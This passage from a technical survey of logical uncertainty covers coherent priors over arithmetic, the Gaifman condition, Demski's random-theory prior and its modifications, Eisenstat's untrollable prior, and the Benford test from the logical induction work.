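A coherent reasoner who gives a law any positive probability will learn to predict its instances, with or without the Gaifman condition. The probability of the conjunction F(0) and ... and F(n) can't rise as n grows, and it can't fall below the probability of the law. These probabilities therefore converge to a positive limit, so the ratio of each to the one before tends to 1. That ratio is the probability of the next instance given all the earlier ones. With the Gaifman condition, the reasoner also becomes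 confident in the law itself.

### Priors that can confirm every universal law

Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior that is consistent with what an agent already believes and reduces to ordinary deduction when all its beliefs are certain. They also wanted it to learn from evidence by Bayes' rule, including evidence for universal laws. They use higher-order logic, in which sentences can be about all properties or all functions as well as all individuals. Their priors are coherent over pure logic, and axioms such as those of arithmetic are added later as part of what the agent knows.

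An agent can never learn a law that starts with probability 0, so one might want a prior that gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model. Hutter and colleagues call this the strong Cournot condition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability 1, if singled out in advance, is certain to happen. The condition can conflict with the Gaifman condition. For example, the negation of Con(PA) is true in some models of PA, but a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives the axioms of PA probability 1 must give that negation probability 0.

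The solution is to require positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model. In such a model, any two different functions give different results for some object that has a name in the language. A property counts as a function whose results are "true" and "false", so a property that doesn't hold of everything must fail for a named object. The model with the exceptional non-standard number is not separating, because the exception has no name in the language. A coherent prior can confirm every universal law that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies both the Gaifman condition and this weaker Cournot condition.

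Such a prior exists. To construct it, we list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one separating model for each, and give the model for sentence i the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1. We define P(A) as the total weight of the chosen models in which A is true. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because the model chosen for it has positive weight. The Gaifman condition holds because any law that fails in a chosen model fails at a named instance.

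This is a mixture of models, much as M is a mixture of programs. A sentence's place in the list determines its weight, so simple laws have an advantage only if we put them near the top. The prior is hard to compute because no program can determine which sentences have a separating model. The infinite sum is not the obstacle, since the first 99 models carry 99% of the weight.

The result also depends on which expressions the language contains. Suppose we add an operator that forms the expression "the unique number that lacks B". In the model with one exception, this expression refers to the exception. The ordinary numerals then no longer cover everything that has a name, and observing B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on no longer guarantees that the law will be confirmed. Hutter and colleagues don't know how to prevent this by adding axioms. They leave the operator out, which loses little because one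 can rewrite sentences that contain it.

### Black ravens

Their main example is the law that all ravens are black. Number the ravens and let B(i) mean that raven i is black. Under a prior that satisfies both conditions, the probability of the law tends to 1 as the agent sees more and more black ravens and none of any other color.

A prior that looks more neutral can prevent an agent from ever learning that all ravens are black. Suppose the agent treats the colours of ravens as independent tosses of a fair coin. After any number of black ravens, the next one is still black with probability 1/2. The law that all ravens are black implies that the next twenty are black, so its probability is less than one in a million. Considering more ravens makes this bound as small as we like, so the probability is exactly 0. The agent is therefore certain that some raven is not black, and it remains certain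 however many black ravens it sees.

If we instead give the law itself probability 1/2 and leave the other half to the coin tosses, seeing ten black ravens raises its probability to 1024/1025. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior must account for sentences with quantifiers ("every", "some") from the beginning, even if the agent only wants to predict the next raven. They found no simple rule for assigning probabilities one sentence at a time that allows all universal laws to be confirmed.

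### Extending a few beliefs to all sentences

An agent usually starts with probabilities for a few sentences and needs probabilities for others. A set of n sentences has 2^n combinations of truth values. Hutter and colleagues show that the starting probabilities extend to a coherent assignment exactly when we can give these combinations non-negative weights that add up to 1, with weight 0 for every inconsistent combination and each sentence's probability equal to the total weight of the combinations in which it is true.

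There are usually many extensions. To choose one, they start from a prior ξ and look for the assignment that meets the constraints while departing from ξ as little as possible. They measure the departure by relative entropy, which is the sum of

P(c) · log(P(c)/ξ(c))

over the combinations c, or its limit as further sentences make the combinations finer. The solution changes the probabilities of the 2^n combinations and keeps all of ξ's conditional probabilities within each one:

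P(A) = Σ P(c) · ξ(A | c).

Suppose ξ gives A probability 0.5, and gives a sentence C probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. Then C has probability 0.55 under ξ. If the agent instead gives A probability 0.8, the new probability of C is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. When the agent is certain of all n sentences, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning on their conjunction, so everything they imply gets probability 1. The new assignment also satisfies the Gaifman condition whenever ξ does.

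Hutter and colleagues sketch how an agent could use this. It stores its background knowledge as sentences with probabilities, extends these to all sentences, and records what it observes each second. To judge whether all ravens are black, it conditions on its observations and passes the resulting probability to "some decision process" that maximises utility. They call this agent fictitious because many of the steps are incomputable, and they describe finding workable approximations as an open problem. They guarantee only that the agent's confidence in a true law tends to 1 in the limit. They give the decision process a single line, but it raises its own difficulties, which later sections cover.

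### Why the Gaifman condition leads to arithmetical truth

Gaifman and Marc Snir studied the computability of such priors in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982). They added predicates for observations, such as "the nth raven is black", to the language of arithmetic. All their models have the natural numbers as their domain and differ only in the observations, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1.

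Mercier and colleagues show that this design already implies the Gaifman condition. If a model contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, then "some number has F" is true in it exactly when at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2), ... is true. The probability of "some number has F" is therefore the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of F(0), ..., F(n) is true. Giving up the Gaifman condition requires allowing non-standard models as well.

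If we allow all models of PA but keep the condition, P is still completely determined on arithmetic, giving every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The twin prime conjecture shows why. It states that for every n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime.

For particular values of n and p, PA can settle by calculation whether p is such a prime. For a given n, if a suitable p exists, PA proves that it does, and the claim for this n has probability 1. If none exists, PA refutes every candidate. Every finite list of candidates then has probability 0 of containing a suitable one, so by the Gaifman condition the claim for this n also has probability 0. The conjecture says that the claim holds for every n. If the conjecture is true, all its instances have probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture. If it is false, some instance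 has probability 0, and so does the conjecture. P therefore gives the correct answer to an open problem without any data about particular primes.

The general proof repeats this step for each further quantifier, and every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front. (In the printed statement of the theorem, the additivity condition has a product, P(A) · P(B), where it needs a sum. This must be a misprint, since the proof relies on P(not A) = 1 − P(A).)

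Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If there were such a formula, we could use it to write a sentence that is true if and only if it isn't true. Since P(A) = 1 exactly when A is true, no formula can define P either. This is much worse than being uncomputable, because formulas of arithmetic can define many uncomputable functions. They can define every limit-computable function, and every function that we could compute if we had the answers to the halting problem, or the answers to the halting problem for programs that have access to those answers, and so on through any finite number of levels. No formula can define the prior constructed by Hutter and colleagues either, because conditioning it on the axioms of arithmetic would produce such a P.

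Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and avoided it by changing the definition. They called a prior definable if its values are definable on simple combinations of observations, such as "raven 3 is black and raven 5 is not", since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such combinations contain no arithmetic apart from numerals, so there would be no reason to include arithmetic in the language. A compromise is to allow sentences with up to some fixed number of alternations between "every" and "some", because arithmetic can define truth for these. But a computable prior would then cover only sentences whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, like "there is a prime between 100 and 200", which Mercier and colleagues reject as too restrictive.

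Gaifman and Snir's definition is reasonable for someone who wants to predict empirical facts, such as the color of ravens, and takes mathematics for granted. It is of no use for logical uncertainty, because a reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition already knows whether each arithmetical law is true. We wanted instances to confirm universal laws, but this reasoner learns nothing about an arithmetical law from checking its instances.

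### Limit-computable priors

Without the Gaifman condition, we can define a coherent prior that is limit computable. Mercier and colleagues start from the background section's sentence-by-sentence construction of a completion. The completion is not computable, but Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that it is definable in arithmetic.

A program can approach the completion by guessing. It assumes that each new sentence is consistent with the earlier choices while searching for contradictions. When it finds one, it revises the last choice involved and continues from there. There are only 2^n ways to settle the first n sentences, and the program never returns to one it has ruled out, so the first n choices change at most 2^n − 1 times and then stay fixed. However, there is no computable bound on when the last change happens.

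We can turn the finished completion into a coherent assignment by giving probability 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to the rest. This is a poor prior, because conditioning never changes a probability of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues improve on it by starting the procedure from several sets of assumptions about observations and mixing the results. One completion might start from "raven 1 is black" and another from "raven 1 is not black", each with weight 1/2. The mixture is still limit computable, and evidence can change its probabilities.

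The prior can't change much, though. Each completion in the mixture decides every sentence, so a few well-chosen observations are enough to eliminate all but one, and after that further updating leaves the probabilities unchanged. The theorem shows that limit-computable coherent priors exist, but doesn't give one we would want to use. Demski's prior, the subject of the next section, mixes infinitely many completions.

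Mercier and colleagues are dissatisfied with limit computability in any case. They compare it with large-sample statistics, whose guarantees also hold only in the limit. Statisticians trust those guarantees when they know how fast an estimate converges, but no such rate is available for a limit-computable prior. Conditioning does not help, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers and so is also limit computable, with the same lack of error bounds.

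### Why no coherent prior is computable

For coherent priors, approximating probabilities from below, as we can for M, is no easier than computing them. A program that does this gives increasing lower bounds on both P(A) and P(not A) for every sentence A. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, each lower bound on P(not A) gives an upper bound on P(A). The bounds converge to P(A), so we can compute it to any accuracy.

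Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent assignment over PA is computable. They follow a path of positive probability through the tree of sentences:

1. Suppose a program computes P(A) to any desired accuracy for every sentence A, and P is coherent over PA.
2. Take the first sentence, A₁. P(A₁) and P(not A₁) add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Computing both to within 1/10 is enough to find one that is certainly positive. Keep that sentence.
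3. Suppose we have kept n sentences and their conjunction C has positive probability. For the next sentence A, P(C and A) and P(C and not A) add up to P(C), so at least one is positive. Compute both with increasing accuracy until one of them is clearly above 0, and keep A or "not A" accordingly.
4. Continue forever. Any finite number of the kept sentences are jointly consistent with PA, because P would otherwise give their conjunction probability 0. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so the whole infinite set is consistent with PA as well.
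5. The set contains each sentence or its negation, so it is a completion of PA, and we have described a program that computes it. But PA has no computable completion, so P can't be computable.

The program in step 3 only waits for evidence that a probability is positive, and this evidence must eventually arrive. It never has to determine whether a probability is exactly 0, which no program can do in general.

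The proof needs additivity, which guarantees a branch of positive probability at every step and excludes the inconsistent ones. In their conclusion, Mercier and colleagues suggest that the result is unsurprising, because a function that gives every theorem probability 1 must have some way of recognising theorems. That property alone is not enough, since the function that gives every sentence probability 1 also has it, and a program can compute that function without recognising anything. A coherent P may also give probability 1 to many sentences that are not theorems, so we can't identify the theorems just by checking which sentences have probability 1.

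### Giving up consistency

An expressive language, the ability to become certain of universal laws, and computable probabilities are therefore in conflict. If we give up certainty about laws, the priors become limit computable instead of undefinable, but they are still not computable. To get a computable prior over all of arithmetic, we have to give up coherence. A more expressive language would presumably make the problem worse, and Mercier and colleagues note that real scientific hypotheses need one, since physics and statistics use calculus and measure theory.

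They suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. The proposal to use M for truth values was of this kind, and its weakness was that nothing connected the probability of a sentence with that of its consequences. Mercier and colleagues would add a modest connection:

P(B | A, A implies B) = 1.

An agent that has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, should conclude B, but it needn't know every theorem in advance.

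Taken literally, this rule makes the agent logically omniscient again once it has learned the axioms of PA and those of logic. If the rule holds for all A and B, then almost every world that contains A and "A implies B" also contains B. A proof in a standard system consists of such axioms and steps from A and "A implies B" to B (with suitable axioms for the quantifiers), so applying the rule repeatedly gives every theorem probability 1. Allowing inconsistent worlds doesn't prevent this, since a world that contains the axioms, a contradiction and everything that follows by the rule contains every sentence.

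The rule can help only if it is limited to inferences the agent has had time to make. Hacking requires a reasoner to respect an implication only after proving it, which meets this restriction but does not determine the probabilities of unproved sentences. Logical induction makes time part of the theory by giving the reasoner a new set of probabilities each day, which become coherent only in the limit.

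## Priors that build a theory one random sentence at a time

M is the distribution over the outputs of a universal machine fed with coin flips. Demski's 2012 prior applies the same idea to theories. A random process draws sentences, with shorter ones more likely, and discards any that contradict those it has kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the finished theory. Unlike M, this prior is coherent. It is also limit computable, which is impossible for any prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition.

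### Drawing a theory at random

Demski generates a sentence by choosing each symbol at random according to the grammar of the language. For a numbered symbol, such as the 27th variable, the generator repeatedly either picks one of the ten digits or stops, with probability 1/11 for each option. Every further symbol takes another random choice, so long sentences are rare. We write w(S) for the probability of generating S in a single draw.

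The theory starts out empty, or with some axioms such as those of PA. We draw a sentence, keep it if it is consistent with everything we have so far, discard it otherwise, and go on forever. P(S) is the probability that we keep S at some point.

Suppose the generator can produce only three sentences: "p" with probability 1/2, "not-p and q" with probability 1/4, and "not-q" with probability 1/4.

| First sentence drawn | Probability | What can still join it | Finished theory |
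|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/2 | not-q | {p, not-q} |
| not-p and q | 1/4 | nothing | {not-p, q} |
| not-q | 1/4 | p | {p, not-q} |

The finished theory is {p, not-q} with probability 3/4 and {not-p, q} with probability 1/4. So p has probability 3/4, although its weight in the generator is only 1/2. Its probability is higher than its weight because drawing "not-q" first rules out the only sentence that could block p, and p can still be added later.

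The real generator can produce every sentence, and coherence depends on this. A theorem S never contradicts a consistent theory, so it has a chance of at least w(S) of joining at each draw, and with probability 1 it eventually does. The same holds for anything that follows from the sentences kept so far. For any sentence A, exactly one of A and "not A" ends up in the theory, because either the theory at some point implies one of them, or both remain possible until we draw one. If we start with the axioms of PA, the process therefore produces a random completion of PA, and probabilities from a random completion are coherent.

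Any sentence S consistent with the axioms could be drawn first, so P(S) is at least w(S). This resembles M's dominance, but it rules out the Gaifman condition, because the negation of Con(PA) also gets positive probability. Demski acknowledges that the probability of a universal law need not tend to 1 as we see more instances.

### Approximating the prior

No program can determine in general whether a sentence contradicts the ones we have kept. The mailing-list message *prior over assertions* (Demski, 2009) compares an inconsistent theory to a program with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws all its earlier output. When we approximate M, we only add weight, but here we sometimes have to remove it because a theory that made predictions turns out to be inconsistent. We add each theory's weight at most once and remove it at most once, so the N shortest theories all eventually reach their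 final state. The total weight of the longer theories shrinks as N grows.

The 2012 paper gives a sampling procedure based on this observation. To estimate P(A), we build many random theories, and for theory number t we do the following:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence, add it to the list, and search for a contradiction for t units of time.
3. If the search finds one, backtrack by removing the sentence just added.
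4. Return to step 2 until the list contains A or "not A", and record which.

The estimate is the share of lists that ended with A. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so lists with an undetected contradiction become arbitrarily rare as t grows, while consistent lists do not. The estimate therefore converges to P(A). (In the printed pseudocode, drawing A ends the run even if the search has just rejected it. This must be a slip, since according to the text the run ends when the theory includes A or its negation.) The remaining error can have no computable bound, because no coherent assignment over PA is computable.

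While t is too small for the search to find a proof of A, the procedure treats A like a sentence that PA leaves open. Demski considered this an advantage. If a law has a proof that is too long to find, its estimated probability should still tend to rise as its instances turn out true. He noted that making this precise requires further assumptions about the search.

Demski also compared the prior with priors over bit sequences. Logic can describe a sequence using a constant for the whole sequence and two functions that put a 0 or a 1 in front of another sequence, so the prior gives a probability to every finite beginning. Demski conjectured that the resulting sequence prior is exponentially equivalent to M′₂, the mixture of pair-printing programs in which a program drops out once it contradicts itself. A prior Q exponentially dominates a prior R if there are positive constants a and b with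 Q(x) > a · R(x)^b for every x, and the two are equivalent if each dominates the other. Roughly, reaching a conclusion with one of two equivalent priors may take three times as much evidence as with the other, but the multiple cannot grow without limit.

He argued that M′₂ includes a program that reads random sentences and prints whatever bits follow from them, and that logic can describe any program at a length proportional to the program's own. He called this argument too informal to count as a proof. The first half also needs a repair. An endless stream of independent random sentences will almost surely include both a sentence and its negation, so the program would have to stop reading at some point.

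### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Convergence to a coherent assignment is a weak requirement, because an approximation can give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof and still have a coherent limit. But the probabilities before the proof are what matter for logical uncertainty, so *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) proposed a condition on the approximations themselves.

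Let Pₙ(S) be the estimate for S at stage n. A sequence of sentences S₁, S₂, ... is quickly computable if a program prints them in order and needs only polynomial time in n to reach Sₙ. The estimates are uniformly coherent if three conditions hold:

- The probability of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
- Pₙ(Sₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next.
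- Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true.

Most of the useful consequences come from the third condition. If a fast program prints only theorems, we can take them as Aₙ and let Bₙ and Cₙ both be the fixed contradiction, and the condition then implies that Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1. This holds even if the shortest proof of Aₙ grows faster than exponentially and is far too long to find by stage n. Similarly, if a fast program prints pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the difference between their probabilities tends to 0. In a quickly computable sequence of mutually exclusive sentences, the probability of the n-th sentence at stage n tends to 0. Since a sequence may repeat one sentence forever, the conditions also imply that the estimates for each sentence converge and that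 the limits are coherent.

To get estimates like this, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant modified the prior to draw programs instead of sentences. We feed random bits to a universal machine and read its output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the sentences we have already kept, we add all of it; otherwise we discard all of it. Garrabrant mainly credits Fallenstein for the proof that this works.

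The proof for theorems uses a program T that prints the theorems A₁, A₂, and so on. Random bits produce T with positive probability, so if we draw enough programs, we will almost certainly draw T. A consistent theory can't contradict a theorem, so only inconsistent material drawn before T can keep T out. With enough time, we find the contradictions in that material and discard it. From then on, the theory almost certainly contains all of T's output, including the latest theorem Aₙ, whose proof nobody has found.

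The original prior can't always do the same by drawing the single sentence "every sentence that T prints is true". *Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* explains that the original prior may first draw "T prints at least one false sentence". Even if T prints only theorems, this is consistent with PA, because the false sentence may appear at a non-standard time, after all the ordinary steps. Once the theory says that T prints a false sentence, the general claim that everything T prints is true can never be added. The modified prior may also add the sentence that T prints something false, but it can still add T's output later, because the output consists of separate sentences, each of which is consistent with the theory.

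Stage n of the approximation uses 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each and runs the machine for 2ⁿ steps on each string. It rejects a list if a proof of length at most 2ⁿ refutes it, or if, for some sentence A, proofs within that length refute both the list with A added and the list with "not A" added. The second rule prevents dead ends, in which the theory can accept neither a sentence nor its negation. The estimate Pₙ(S) is the probability that the theory accepts S when all the bits are random. Calculating it by brute force at stage 3 would require checking 2^64 combinations of bits. Uniform coherence limits how many stages it takes to recognise a pattern, but not how long each stage takes.

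Uniform coherence also doesn't require estimates to match the frequency with which similar sentences turn out true. Its conditions concern sentences that are provable, equivalent or mutually exclusive. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had no reason to expect that a uniformly coherent approximation would assign 10% probability to each possible value of a distant digit of pi.

### Does the modified prior learn from observations?

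Frequencies also cause difficulties when the data come from outside mathematics. Suppose we add a predicate B to the language of PA and let B(n) mean that the n-th toss of a coin came up heads. The coin lands heads 30% of the time. M learns to predict such a coin, and we want the modified prior to do so too. Demski initially argued that it does not, in what he called a proof sketch with a hole at the end.

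Demski's argument compares programs that guess every toss with programs that print nothing for a long time. After 100 tosses, even a program that turns its random bits into guesses with the right frequencies has matched the data with a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−27). A program that prints nothing about the first 100 tosses and then guesses the 101st can't have been wrong about them. Its weight depends only on how hard it is to specify the number 101, which lowers the weight by a factor of perhaps ten thousand. Such programs would therefore far outweigh those that guess every toss, and their guess about toss 101 doesn't depend on the earlier tosses. The sketch is incomplete because many other programs guess some tosses and skip others. Demski thought it very unlikely that these would correct the forecast, but he couldn't rule it out.

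In *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, Demski reported a more basic fault in the argument, which assumes that we add each observed toss to the theory as an axiom. The theory then contains the tosses from the start, so we never test the silent programs against them. If we instead condition on the tosses in the ordinary way, we use the probability that a random theory contains all of them. When a theory begins with a silent program, later draws still have to settle the first 100 tosses and match the data. Such a theory loses probability at about the same rate as the others, so he concluded that there is no problem.

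This fixes the prior for coin tosses but probably not for the digits of pi. The digits follow from the axioms, so we can't choose to condition on them instead. The approximation rejects a program that outputs a wrong digit as soon as it can refute that digit, but it never rejects a program for leaving digits out. Demski recalled that the original worry was about sequences like this, although his sketch covered a different case and he didn't work this one out.

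### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano found a related fault in the original prior at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in December 2013. Hahn sets out the objection in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. The workshop participants wanted a prior with four properties. It should be computable for any finite stock of sentences and quick to update, at least approximately. It should converge as the stock grows. It should give a possible sentence of length ℓ a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ). Lastly, if we learn that 90% of a long list of sentences are true, it should give each sentence on the list a probability of about 0.9, unless logical constraints rule this out.

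Demski's prior has the second and third properties but lacks the last. Let F(1), F(2), ... be sentences that no axiom constrains, and suppose we learn that exactly 90% of the sentences F(1) to F(10^100) are true. The random process draws F(n) and "not F(n)" equally often, so at first it makes each sentence true with probability 0.5. Once it has settled about 2 × 10^99 of them, about half of those are false, which is the 10% of the total allowed, so all the remaining sentences have to be true. If the process reached the sentences in a random order, each would be true with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as it should be. But it tends to draw short sentences first. F(1) is almost certainly among the early ones, so its probability stays close to 0.5. The same is true of F(c) if c is an enormous number with a short formula.

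For example, suppose exactly nine of the ten sentences F(1) to F(10) are true, and the process settles them in order. F(1) is false with probability 1/2, in which case all the others are true. Otherwise, F(2) is false with probability 1/2, and so on.

| Sentence | Probability of being true | What we would want |
|---|---|---|
| F(1) | 50% | 90% |
| F(2) | 75% | 90% |
| F(3) | 87.5% | 90% |
| F(10) | 99.8% | 90% |

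A reasoner with this prior expects about half of all easily described cases to be exceptions to the rule, only because they are easy to describe.

The distinction between axioms and conditioning, which resolved the objection about coin tosses, doesn't help here. The 90% statement can end up in a random theory in two ways. The process may draw the statement early on, which takes a few hundred bits at most, or fair coin tosses may happen to give 90%, which has a probability far below 2^(−10^99). So when we condition on the statement, practically all the weight goes to theories that contained it nearly from the start.

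Hahn lists three possible repairs and says that none is a complete proposal. The one he found most promising changes the evidence, so that we condition on the statement that an F(n) drawn at random, with short ones more likely, is true with probability 90%. The language then needs symbols for the generator's own weights, and coherence needs extra rules for those symbols. This would give the right answer for F(1), but only if the evidence comes in this form. It does not help someone who simply counts the cases and finds 90% of them true. Christiano also suggested defining the prior as the coherent assignment that maximises a function similar to entropy, mainly because this might be easier to compute. The third idea was to draw groups of sentences at once and favor those that compress the list.

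### Moving a probability up and down with true theorems

Updating Demski's prior on a theorem has no effect, because every theorem already has probability 1. A reasoner that can calculate its probabilities has to give some theorems less than 1, and a natural way to update it is to condition on each theorem when someone proves it. However, Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which proofs to present can push such a reasoner's probabilities up or down at will with only valid proofs.

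The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Garrabrant. Let P be a computable assignment that respects propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") and gives every theorem a positive probability. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

First we need a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Suppose there were none. Then P(t | x) would exceed 1/2 for every theorem t and fall below 1/2 for every sentence that PA refutes, since the negation of such a sentence is a theorem. A program that calculates P(s | x) for any sentence s, and outputs yes if it exceeds 1/2 and no otherwise, would therefore output yes for all theorems and no for all refutable sentences. But we can build the program q from the background section for this test, so that q does the opposite of what the test predicts about it. Since q always halts, PA proves or refutes "q outputs 0", and the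 test is wrong about that sentence, which contradicts the assumption.

Now we present the sentence "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. If x is false, the implication holds, so the update removes no probability from "not x". If x is true, the implication requires t, so x keeps only the part of its probability on which t is also true, which is at most half. The odds of x against "not x" therefore fall by at least half. We can then look for another theorem and repeat the step. If x starts at 80% and each step exactly halves the odds, its probability falls to 50% after two steps and to about 0.4% after ten. To raise the probability of x, we apply the same method to "not x".

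Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size as the original. The proof uses the axiom of choice, so someone who finds the conclusion implausible may reasonably trust the axiom less. The manipulator exploits such reactions by presenting only the implausible consequences of x and leaving out those of "not x".

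If PA neither proves nor disproves x, this can go on forever, and the probability of x never converges. If PA proves x, the reasoner can be almost certain that x is false until it sees the proof. Demski worried less about a hostile mathematician than about a reasoner misleading itself by the order in which it searches for proofs.

He had hoped to avoid such trouble by conditioning on "t is provable" instead of on t, in a logic where provable sentences are true. His main theorem shows that this doesn't work either, under slightly different conditions on x. In a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the real mistake is to ignore where the evidence comes from. If a stranger hands us twenty red balls from a pit, our conclusion about the rest should depend on whether the stranger picked them at random.

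### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the source of the evidence into account. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents it as Demski's original prior with two changes. First, the process discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic, which a program can check. Second, the n-th sentence drawn now stands for the n-th sentence that the reasoner will see proved. When a proof of S arrives at step n, the reasoner therefore conditions on "the n-th sentence is S", and not just on S.

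To update, we put the sentences proved so far at the beginning of the list and continue the random process from there. The new probability of S is the chance that this continuation includes S. As Demski, in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, explains, as long as the list settles neither S nor "not S", either could be the very next sentence. So whatever anyone has proved, and in whatever order,

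w(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − w(not S).

The trick with "x implies t" fails because the reasoner assumes that the sentence at step n was drawn at random, regardless of whether x would turn up later. The implication still has some effect, because x is ruled out if the process later draws "not t". But however many such implications we present, the next draw may still be x.

The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. The process is very likely to draw S or "not S" before it draws anything outside some large finite set of sentences. That set allows only finitely many combinations of truth values, so eventually the proofs have ruled out every combination they ever will, and later proofs hardly change the probability of S. The limit depends on which sentences are eventually proved, but not on their order. If these include all the theorems of PA, the limit is a probability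 distribution over completions of PA.

A program can compute the prior to any accuracy. Suppose w(S) and w(not S) are both 0.001. While S is open, each draw has a chance of at least 0.002 of settling it, so the chance that S remains open after 10,000 draws is at most about two in a billion. The prior's computability doesn't conflict with the theorem that no coherent assignment over PA is computable, because before any updates the prior is coherent only with respect to propositional logic.

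One commenter on Demski's illustrated version noted that the bounds protect very few sentences. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For all others the guaranteed minimum probability is below 1%, and a manipulator may still be able to move most of them across nearly the whole range before they settle. The reasoner also never learns anything about the source of its theorems. After a thousand theorems chosen to discredit x, it still expects the next one to be an ordinary random draw. In effect, this replaces one unexamined assumption about the evidence with another, although the new one does limit the damage a manipulator can do.

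The reasoner also loses an advantage of the modified prior. It can't come to trust a program that has printed only theorems so far, because Eisenstat's prior draws single sentences and excludes only contradictions in propositional logic. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, suspects that one can't simply combine the two priors. If a prior gives positive probability to the whole output of a program, we may have to wait arbitrarily long to find out whether the program will ever print S, so we know of no time by which we can estimate P(S) to a given accuracy.

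Appel's alternative is to draw programs that inspect a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit. Propositional consistency is one such test, and "never contradict what program T prints" is another. Tests that have accepted all the theorems so far help to choose the next sentence, and a test drops out when it runs over time or rejects both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner could thus learn to trust T one sentence at a time. But Appel soon noticed that a good test may eventually reject both a sentence and its negation because the list already contains an undetected contradiction. The prior would then assign a probability near 1 that a rule which has always held will eventually fail. The proposal remains a sketch, with most of its expected properties unproved.

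Demski himself came to doubt that a reasoner has to respond to proofs by conditioning at all. He had insisted on it because a reasoner ought to approve of the way it will change its mind. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he argues that a weaker condition is enough for this:

P(S | tomorrow's probability for S is p) = p.

A reasoner that meets this condition would adopt tomorrow's estimate today if it knew what that estimate was. If it could predict exactly how it will respond to each proof, it would have to respond by conditioning. But tomorrow's estimate may depend on a long calculation that the reasoner has not yet done, and then it can trust the result without being able to derive that result from its present probabilities.

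## Logical induction: a market in sentences

None of the constructions so far is guaranteed to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability near 10%. In 2015, researchers at MIRI turned this kind of judgement into a formal test and found an algorithm that passes it. Their algorithm matches frequencies but does not account for the logical relations between sentences. The modified Demski prior accounts for those relations but may not match frequencies. Logical induction, which followed in 2016, does both. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where programs bet on sentences.

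### The Benford test

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law puts the frequency of the first digit d at log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, apply it to powers of 3 that are too large to calculate. They use a notation in which 3↑k means 3^k and each additional arrow repeats the operation before it, so that 3↑↑k is a tower of k threes. The test uses these numbers:

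- 3↑3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes
- 3↑↑↑↑3, and so on, with one more arrow each time.

Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number. But the number is a power of 3, so the sensible probability for "its first digit is a 1" is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of the n-th number is a 1" tends to log₁₀(2) as n grows. The program's time limit depends on the sentence's position in a fixed list of all sentences. The limit may grow extremely fast, but the numbers eventually outgrow it.

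A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also defined a general version, which requires saying when a frequency is the right probability to use. If some quick rule picked out cases where a first digit of 1 is more common, 0.301 would be the wrong answer for those cases. They call an infinite set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

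- ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves or refutes every sentence in the set.
- A program can recognise the sentences in the set within the time limit.
- If another program W picks out a subset within the time limit, the share of theorems among the first m sentences of the subset differs from p by less than c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

Here K(W) is the length of W in bits, and c is a constant for the whole set. Without these two factors, the permitted difference is about 0.015 after ten thousand sentences and 0.0016 after a million. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the results of repeated coin tosses stray from their average. If independent tosses of a biased coin determined which sentences were theorems, the set would almost surely be an irreducible pattern.

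To pass the general test, a program must assign probabilities that tend to p along every irreducible pattern with probability p. Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form such a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no quick rule predicts the sentences' truth values, and that the first digits of these particular powers of 3 follow Benford's law. They consider the second assumption unimportant, since any sequence that grows fast enough and follows the law would work as well.

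### An algorithm that looks for reference classes

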